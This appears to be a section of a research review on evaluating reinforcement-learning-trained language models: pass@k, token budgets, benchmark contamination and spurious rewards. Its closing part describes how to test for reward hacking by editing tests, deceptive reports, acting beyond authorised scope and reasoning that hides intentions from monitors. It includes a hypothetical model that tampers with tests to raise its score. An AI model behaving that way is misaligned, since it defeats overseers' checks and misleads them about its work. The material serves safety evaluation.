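Outcome RL usually raises the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. If researchers allow hundreds of attempts at each problem and count it as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model before RL training often catches up. The number of attempts can therefore affect which model ranks higher, and so can the token limit for each attempt.

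### Defining and estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. A model that succeeds with probability p per attempt fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the benchmark's problems.

Testers don't know p. They could replace it with c/n, the share of correct answers among n attempts, but the resulting estimate is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced for programming tests in 2021, avoids this bias:

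$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 77.8%. Using 0.2 for p would give 67.2%. Sampling many more attempts than k helps, because when n = k the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1.

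### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose model A solves each problem in 60% of a test with probability 0.3 per attempt, solves each problem in another 30% with probability 0.02, and never solves the rest. Model B solves each problem in the same 60% with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves any others.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.6% | 47.9% | 61.0% | 68.1% | 81.8% |
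| Model B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Pass@1 is the right measure for someone who will use the first answer. Pass@64 matters to someone who can check all 64 attempts, for instance by running a program's tests. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 also helps predict scores after further RL.

A high pass@k is of little practical use without a reliable way to check answers. On one of the harder problems, 64 attempts by model A average 1.3 correct answers and 62.7 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones would pass about 3.1 wrong answers, so only 29% of the answers it accepts would be right. On the easier problems, 90% would be right.

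Majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, needs no checker but misses correct answers that appear only rarely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With 16 attempts per problem, at least one answer was correct on 30.0% of the problems before RL and 40.0% after it. Majority voting picked the correct answer on only 16.7% of the problems before RL and 25.8% after it.

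### Whether outcome RL adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute about whether outcome RL gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. The study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar tests on code and problems with images. The RL models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

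Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, though this may reflect the strength of its teacher.

Their strongest claim was that the RL models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Part of their evidence was that a base model assigned high probability to an RL model's answers, but they tested this on only two AIME problems.

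Several studies from 2026 support the reliability view. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked changes inside models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. They used the same SAE throughout training, so each feature had the same meaning before and after RL. Most of the features that RL strengthened concerned layout, such as breaks between steps.

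The researchers then took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered wrongly before RL and correctly after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. However, it succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so many of these problems were already easily within its ability. With only 29 problems tested, up to about 10% of such problems could still be beyond the base model in 64 attempts. Training for another 2,000 updates raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues call this a modest gain in reasoning, but the model could again have scored higher on single attempts by becoming more reliable.

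Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, measured how many extra attempts a base model needs to match its RL version. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with 24 ways of sampling text. With up to four attempts, the base model did not match the RL model under any of them. With eight attempts it matched or beat the RL model under two, and with 16 under 13. They describe the exchange rate with this rule:

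$$N_{\text{base}}\approx\alpha N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}$$

N is the number of attempts, and α and β depend on the model and benchmark. On MATH500, β is below 1, so when the RL model's attempts double, the base model can match it without doubling its own. The rule predicted the RL model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points. The rule somewhat favours the base model, which could use whichever sampling method fitted best while the RL model kept its default.

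On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues sampled each model 512 times per problem and found that RL's advantage lasted longer.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

They also combined the two models, using the RL model's most likely next token where it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The combination recovered 90.5% of RL's gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, 6.1 points more than the RL model alone. Its 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance. These results suggest that most of RL's benefit comes from a small number of token choices, and that a model could have it without losing so much variety.

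Outcome RL doesn't always narrow coverage. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually lowered pass@1024 (the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts) on mathematics, even as it raised pass@1. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems improved both measures. Single attempts succeeded 9.9% of the time, up from 3.8%, and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts reached 51.0%, compared with 34.0% before RL. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a code benchmark.

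They also had a language model classify the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. These strategies may not be new to the base model, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

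Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses its existing strategies. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.025% to 0.075% per attempt, pass@1024 rises from 23% to 54%. A change in pass@k therefore can't show whether RL created an ability.

A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use values of k that are practical to run. The dispute therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts. For mathematics problems and RL runs of the size studied here, most of the measured gain looks like greater reliability. Longer training may be different, because Sun and colleagues cite work by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) in which a model solved tasks after prolonged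 RL that the base model had failed even with many attempts.

### Lucky guesses

More attempts give a model more chances to reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Random guessing on four-option questions has a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@256 of 23%. Guessing may also help base models more than RL-trained models, because base models' answers vary more. In the AIME experiment, 16 attempts at a problem produced an average of 9.4 different final answers before RL and 8.0 after.

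Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Their code results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the RL models there too.

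Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could still change the result on a particular short-answer test. According to Cheng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that marking the reasoning as well as the answer can change comparisons of coverage. Testers can report the score expected from guessing and have people check the reasoning on rarely solved problems. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to large k.

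### Agents: attempts and turns

An agent's budget includes the number of times it can use its tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to answer questions with a search tool. Imitation and outcome RL used the same 200 questions. The test included 100 "bridge" questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, in which the first search should supply the name to look up in the second.

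| Bridge questions | k = 1, T = 1 | k = 64, T = 1 | k = 1, T = 5 | k = 64, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.7% | 67.0% | 36.3% | 77.0% |
| After imitation | 14.6% | 54.0% | 27.4% | 73.0% |
| After outcome RL | 27.2% | 71.0% | 33.5% | 81.0% |

Here the RL model is slightly behind at one attempt and ahead at 64, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do on tasks whose steps depend on one another. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, the starting model and the RL model each solved 84 when given 64 attempts per problem.

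The averages don't show how few questions separate the models. This is clearer if we sort the problems into those that both models solve, only one solves or neither solves, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) does. With 64 attempts and five searches, the RL model solved five bridge questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The starting model may also be able to solve the five questions it missed, since a problem that it solves in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64.

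The difference between RL and imitation is less likely to be chance. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved one that the RL model missed. Equal models would split this way about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal, because the questions were the same. But the imitation model trained for about 12 minutes on demonstrations built from templates, while the RL model trained for 55 hours on its own attempts. The demonstrations may explain why the imitation model tried far fewer different search sequences per question, an average of 14.7 compared with 40.1 for the starting model.

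Allowing an agent more rounds can lower its score. In Zhai and colleagues' results on questions that compare two things, the starting model's single-attempt score fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, perhaps because the agent kept searching when it could have answered. This contradicts their argument that PASS@(k,T) can never fall as T grows, since an agent can ignore extra rounds. A comparison of agents should therefore cover several values of T, because the largest may not give every model its best score.

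### Matching test-time tokens

Equal numbers of attempts can have very different costs. In the AIME experiment, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens before RL to 6,504 after it, so the base model could make two attempts for the price of one. Matching tokens changes the comparison:

| Tokens per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 20.8% (4 attempts) | at least 23% (2 attempts) |
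| 416,000 | 52.5% (128 attempts) | 51.9% (64 attempts) |
| 832,000 | 61.6% (256 attempts) | 57.1% (128 attempts) |

Zhang and colleagues do not give a score for two attempts, but the minimum score for two attempts follows from their scores for one and four, because each extra attempt adds less than the one before. RL's lead lasts beyond 128 attempts when the models get equal attempts, but if they get equal tokens instead, the lead is gone by the time the RL model makes 64 attempts.

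Making a model write longer answers is a poor way to match token counts. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) removed the final answers of a GRPO-trained model, added the word "wait" and made it continue. Average length rose from 19,108 to 23,261 tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.0% to 32.8%. The starting model used only 4,457 tokens per answer and scored 13.4%. A fairer test would let the starting model make four attempts and vote, which would use slightly fewer tokens than one answer from the GRPO model.

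RL can also shorten answers, particularly when training cuts off long ones. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per rollout and no reward for unfinished answers, then tested it on AIME with different limits.

| Limit on answer length, in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
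| Before RL | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After RL | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

A test at the training limit would show a gain of 41 points, while a test at the highest limit would show a loss of 22. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of space on 95% of its answers, so its low score there is weak evidence about whether it could solve the problems with more room.

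The length limit in training seems to cause this effect more than the use of RL does. Training a model to imitate answers that had been cut off produced it too, but training on naturally short answers did not. The shorter answers can also be an advantage. On a graduate-level science test, the trained model scored only 2.2 points lower at the highest limit, and its answers averaged 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150.

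The same caution applies to comparisons of process and outcome rewards. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) rewarded the intermediate internal states of a model that runs its layers repeatedly. On MATH500, this model outperformed one trained with ordinary GRPO at every length limit, but its lead narrowed as the limit rose to 4,096 tokens.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

A graph of accuracy against test-time tokens shows these reversals directly. Testers can make one as follows:

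1. Sample many attempts per problem from each model at several length limits, and record every answer and its length.
2. For each limit and number of attempts, calculate the average tokens per problem, including failed and cut-off attempts.
3. Plot accuracy against this total on a logarithmic scale, with separate curves for pass@k and for a method of choosing one answer, such as majority voting.
4. Choose each model's best combination of length limit and attempts on separate questions, then compare the models at equal cost on the test.

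If the models differ in size, the horizontal axis should show FLOPs instead of tokens. For agents, the total should also include tool fees and the tokens they read from search results.

One model can do better on the pass@k curve and another on the voting curve. In the AIME experiment, the base model needed about 416,000 tokens per problem to match the RL model on pass@k. With majority voting over 16 attempts, it used about 52,000 tokens and scored 16.7%. The RL model scored 19.3% with a single answer of about 6,500 tokens, so for a user without a checker, RL gave at least similar accuracy with an eighth of the tokens.

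## Benchmark choice and contamination

The choice of test can decide which training signal performs best, even when the budgets, tuning and elicitation are fair. A mathematics test with numerical answers favors outcome RL on mathematics, because it measures what that training rewards. If experts mark the written reasoning instead, the test favors process-based training. Imitation does best on tasks that resemble its demonstrations.

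The mix of tasks in a benchmark can change which training method scores higher. Suppose a model trained by outcome RL scores 70% on program-marked tasks and 59% on expert-marked ones, while a process-trained model scores 64% and 68%. With equal numbers of each kind of task, the process-trained model has the higher average, 66% to 64.5%. With three program-marked tasks for every expert-marked one, the outcome RL model does, 67.3% to 65%. Nearly all the comparisons described so far used tasks that a program can mark.

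### A set of tasks that favours no signal

No set of tasks is neutral for every purpose, because the average score depends on how much each kind of task counts. Researchers can choose the weights before training, based on how people will use the model, and report scores for each kind of task separately so that readers can apply other weights. For every training signal, the set should include some tasks similar to those used to train the model with that signal and some unlike them.

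The choice of grader can also bias the comparison. If the verifier that supplied the training reward grades the test, outcome RL benefits from any loopholes the model has learned to exploit. Process-based training gets the same unfair advantage if its process reward model grades the test.

A fair set also needs tasks that no program can mark, such as planning an experiment or summarising conflicting evidence. People can compare two models' answers without knowing which signal trained which model. These comparisons are slow, so researchers may settle for very few tasks. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) studied reward training for judging whether evidence is sufficient. In one of its tests, each trained model produced 160 outputs from just eight templates, each repeated 20 times, and raters marked only 40 of the outputs. The training prompts came from the same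 families of tasks as the test prompts, with no documented check for overlap.

### Leaked items, practice and a strong base model

A test score can overstate what a training signal taught if the model has seen the test items, has practised that type of task, or started from a base model that was already strong in the domain. Each problem needs a different remedy and can favour a different signal.

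Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in any data that shaped the model, including pre-training data, demonstrations, RL problems and the teacher's own training data. A search for identical text finds only some of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased items got past such searches, and in which datasets derived from a benchmark carried its content without an exact match. Repeatedly consulting the same held-out test also lets information from it influence researchers' choices.

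When test items are among the training problems, imitation usually benefits most. Its demonstrations give the student a full worked solution to each leaked item, often several times over, while outcome RL gives it no solution to copy. A teacher that has memorised the test can also pass on solutions when it writes demonstrations for similar problems. If the contamination comes from pre-training, the models trained with each signal all start from the same weights, and the advantage goes to whichever signal best brings out the memorised answers.

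Practice on the type of task being tested is legitimate training, but it makes a comparison unfair if only one model gets it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) named this problem in the title of their paper, *Training on the Test Task*. If the RL problems are competition mathematics and the demonstrations cover general instructions, a competition test favours RL. The choice of RL problems can matter a lot. Salimi and colleagues found that changing them turned gains into losses.

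A comparison favours outcome RL if the base model is already strong in the domain, and imitation of a strong demonstrator if the base model is weak, as Limozin and colleagues' Llama model was.

New test items can help distinguish memorisation, practice on one type of task, and real strength in the domain. If a model's score falls sharply on new items of the same type and difficulty, the model had probably memorised the old ones. If the score stays about the same on those items but falls on other types of task in the same domain, practice is the more likely explanation. If it stays about the same on both, that suggests real strength in the domain. This strength may come from the base model or from the training, and testing the base model on the same items shows which.

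### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how much training on a benchmark's test questions raises a model's score. They used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. They then gave both copies the test and averaged each copy's scores over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions |
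|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions gave almost no extra benefit. The same pattern appeared with a 3-billion-parameter model, with DAPO and with a Llama model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that success on unseen questions no longer shows that an RL-trained model generalises, because the training and test questions are too alike.

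Another possible explanation is that outcome RL memorises little. After training on the MATH test questions, the model still got about a quarter of them wrong. If so, the result is reassuring, since a few leaked prompts would hardly raise the model's score.

The results for imitation were very different. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% after imitating worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after imitating solutions to the test questions. This supports the idea that leaked items help imitation more, but the size of the effect is unreliable because the imitation recipe was damaging the model, which had scored 68.8% before training. On HeadQA, the reported scores after imitation on the test questions match those of the models before this training to two decimal places, at both model sizes, which may be an error.

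On HeadQA, RL on all the training questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 23.0 points, and RL on a tenth of them raised it by 20.7. Before training, the smaller model scored 55.0%, higher than the larger model, so much of the larger model's gain may have come from learning how to answer this type of question.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The hardest case to interpret began in June 2025, when Shao and colleagues reported that GRPO improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5-Math-7B even if a virtual coin toss decided each reward. They trained the model on the same problems with several rewards and recorded these gains, in percentage points:

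| What earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

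Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. Without any RL, making the model begin each answer by proposing to use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. That nearly equals the retest score Chandak and colleagues cited, so much of the apparent gain may have been possible without training.

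Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly.

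Wu, Zhang and colleagues then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems. Because exact answers often had many decimal places, they gave partial reward for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on 300 held-out problems. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than general mathematical strength.

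The partial-problem test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH500. The training experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model. The researchers found that the model assigned a high probability to correct answers on MATH500 but typically about 0.5 on ten-step arithmetic. Random rewards might therefore have failed on the arithmetic because the model was less sure of the answers, whatever the reason.

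Random rewards carry no information, so on average they should not push a model in any direction. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this fact to test RL algorithms for bias. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the true gradient, left performance flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another. Given a choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards the one that the starting model already preferred.

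Clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, may cause this drift. Once the probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the rollout, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. After a fall of more than 20%, GRPO ignores rewards that would lower it further but still applies those that would raise it. Clipping therefore tends to push a token that started at 0.5 back down once it passes 0.6. A token that started at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up, after it falls below 0.68. This means random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

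Experiments have given conflicting results on whether clipping is essential to the gain from random rewards. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, their main runs did not reproduce the gain, though accuracy rose or fell by chance with other seeds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. Because results vary so much between seeds, a handful of runs can't show whether clipping is essential.

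**A match between model and task.** Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether random rewards could help without contamination in *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026). They called a model and task well matched if the model's pass@k on the task was high before RL. One task, Operation, asks models to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Neither model in the study could complete the text of any Operation problem when given part of it, but both could often solve the problems. The logic puzzles in another task, SynLogic, were very hard for both models.

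| Model and task | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |

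Random and wrong rewards helped both the Qwen and Llama models on Operation, so contamination isn't necessary for such gains, and an explanation that applies only to Qwen can't account for them. This fits the view that RL mostly makes existing ability more reliable. The match between a model's existing ability and the task predicts, imperfectly, where gains will appear, but it doesn't explain how they arise. On a task that Wu, Wang and colleagues counted as well matched, wrong rewards lowered Qwen's score from 17.2% to 12.8%.

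### What each explanation accounts for

Later work has not produced an agreed explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and argued that contamination could not be responsible. But they report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH500, so the experiment doesn't rule out contamination. In their mathematical account, random rewards do less harm to models whose rollouts are mostly correct. By their own definitions, though, the average push towards correct rollouts is zero for every model, so the account can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less but not why they rise.

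*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with wrong rewards, the model became more certain of the answers to MATH500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo models became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the text. The researchers also found a group of middle layers that seemed to trigger the retrieval of answers, and changing the strength of certain signals there could raise or lower performance on contaminated tests. This is good evidence that recall plays a part, but they treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, and a question can also change because the model has learned a better answer format. They also counted MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found almost no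 exact recall on it.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting scores | Gains that a better prompt also produces | Gains beyond the best prompted score |
| Memorised test items | Large gains on MATH500 and small ones on newer tests | Gains on Operation |
| Bias in GRPO | How a reward without information can change a model | Gains without clipping, and why the change helps only some models |
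| Match between model and task | Which models gain on which tasks | How the gains arise |

These explanations are compatible. If RL strengthens what a model already tends to do, the score will rise when those tendencies lead to correct answers, whether the tendencies come from memory, a coding habit or real skill. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping and recommend training with spurious rewards as a control.

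Comparing correct rewards with random ones changes how large an effect looks. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH500, only 7.7 more than with random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B gained 41.1 points on SynLogic, 32.4 more than with random rewards. The second experiment is therefore a much better test of what the reward taught. Imitation needs a control as well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which as few as ten demonstrations with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. Comparing real demonstrations with corrupted ones would show how much of imitation's gain comes from the demonstrations' content.

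### Whether imitation memorises and RL generalises

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up a popular view of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether a comparison supports this view depends on how much the test differs from the training tasks and how long each model trains.

A test close to the training data can hide most of the difference between training signals. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence of this from theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Models were trained only on first-order questions (what does Ann think?), then tested on both first-order and second-order ones (what does Ann think Ben thinks?). RL scored 95% and imitation 93% on first-order questions, but on second-order questions RL scored 74% and imitation about 65%. When the stories moved to new settings,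 RL's score dropped by 2.4% and imitation's by 7.1%.

Imitation still helped with the harder questions, where the untrained model scored only about 45%. The result shows weaker transfer after imitation, which is a less serious problem than memorisation.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes that poor transfer is inherent to imitation. It trained models to imitate long reasoning and tested them on mathematics, on other subjects such as code and science, and on general abilities such as following instructions. Performance outside the training domain first fell, then recovered and eventually exceeded that of the base model. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake the dip for a permanent failure. Suppose a base model scores 50% on science questions. RL raises its score to 52%, while imitation lowers it to 45% early in training but raises it to 54% by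 the end. A comparison using the early imitation score would show RL 7 points ahead, even though imitation finishes 2 points ahead.

Recovery also depended on the training data and the model. Weaker models tended to copy surface features of the demonstrations, such as length, without learning reasoning that carried over to other subjects. The survey of imitation for reasoning similarly cites a study in which training on worked reasoning for varied prompts generalised better than RL. But Kang and colleagues' runs with repeated demonstrations showed that longer training isn't always better.

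Even when imitation does transfer poorly, memorisation may not be the cause. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) argues that models trained on worked mathematics often fail to learn when a theorem applies, or which object plays which role in it. In its tests, training on the parts of theorems, without any solved problems, gave consistent gains. The paper covers mainly mathematics and does not examine how the method interacts with RL.

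RL's transfer also has limits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used RL to train five models, each on one difficulty level of the MATH problems. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones. A fair comparison of generalisation therefore needs to test several kinds of change, including new items, harder items and new subjects, and report scores for each at several points in training. The evidence supports the claim that RL often transfers better under the recipes people have tried, but not that imitation can only memorise.

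### Defences against a misleading test

Tests written after training protect against leaked items, but they must be newer than every component used, including any teacher or reward model. Models that have practiced on similar problems still have an advantage, because a new mathematics competition resembles earlier ones. These tests are also often too small for a precise comparison.

For older tests, researchers can search the training data for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer's command line, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about 5 million pairs, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing. The check covers the fine-tuning tasks but not the pre-training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

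The partial-problem test does not require access to the training data, but it needs a baseline because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem in LiveMathBench, which were new problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each reproduced the rest exactly in 5% of cases. On MATH500, the rates were 65.8% for Qwen and 17.8% for Llama. The difference from the rate on new problems is more informative about contamination than the raw completion rate.

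Programs can generate an almost unlimited supply of new problems. But if the same program writes the training and test problems, practice on that type of task still raises test scores. Researchers can reduce this effect by training on five-step problems and testing on ten-step ones, or by using a different program to generate the test. Generated problems with automatic answers also suit outcome RL, so a fair comparison still needs tasks that people must judge.

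Repeating a comparison on several model families shows whether the result depends on one model's training history, but only if the families don't share the same contamination. Qwen3 shows the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5, so testing both is little better than testing one. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 may also be indirectly contaminated by any test items DeepSeek-R1 was trained on. OLMo is especially useful because its developers publish its training data, so researchers can check directly whether a test item was in it.

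## Measuring safety side effects at a comparable point

Besides raising a model's task score, training can change how often the model lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions. Such a change in unwanted behaviour is a safety side effect. Measuring it requires testing the model before and after training. If a model misreports its work in 4% of tests both times, the training had no side effect on that behaviour, although 4% may still be too much. A side effect can also be welcome, as when training makes a model more honest.

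### Five behaviours to test

| Behaviour | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Set programming tasks whose tests no honest program can pass | Attempts that pass anyway, for instance by editing the tests |
| Deception | Log what the model does in a task, then ask it for a report | Reports that contradict the log on facts the model had |
| Acting beyond authorised scope | Limit the model to one folder or server, and leave something useful outside it | Actions outside the limit |
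| Harmful compliance | Pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject | Harmful requests fulfilled and harmless ones refused |
| Reasoning that hides intentions | Show a monitor known cases of misbehaviour, with and without the model's written reasoning | The extra cases that the monitor catches by reading the reasoning |

The fourth row includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For the last row, suppose that before training a monitor catches 40% of known misbehaviour from actions alone and 90% when it also reads the reasoning. If those figures are 40% and 55% after training, the reasoning has lost most of its value for oversight, even if the model misbehaves no more than before.

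No single test can replace the others. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared many such tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce, so the behaviours have something in common. But a model that does well on a deception test could easily do badly on a reward hacking test.

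### How misbehaviour raises a task score

Suppose outcome RL and process-based training each produce a model, and both models attempt 100 programming tasks. The outcome RL model passes the tests on 65 tasks, 15 of them by tampering with the tests. The process-trained model passes on 59, one of them by tampering. The outcome RL model has the higher task score, 65% to 59%, but it solved fewer tasks honestly, 50 to 58.

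This affects training as well as scoring, because outcome RL uses the same kind of score as its reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the general principle in its behavioural selection model. Training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The designers' intentions matter only where they change which behaviour earns reward.

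Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This is a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common during RL. If developers knew which pressure was responsible, they could remove it instead of suppressing the trait it produces. The researchers report verifying the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

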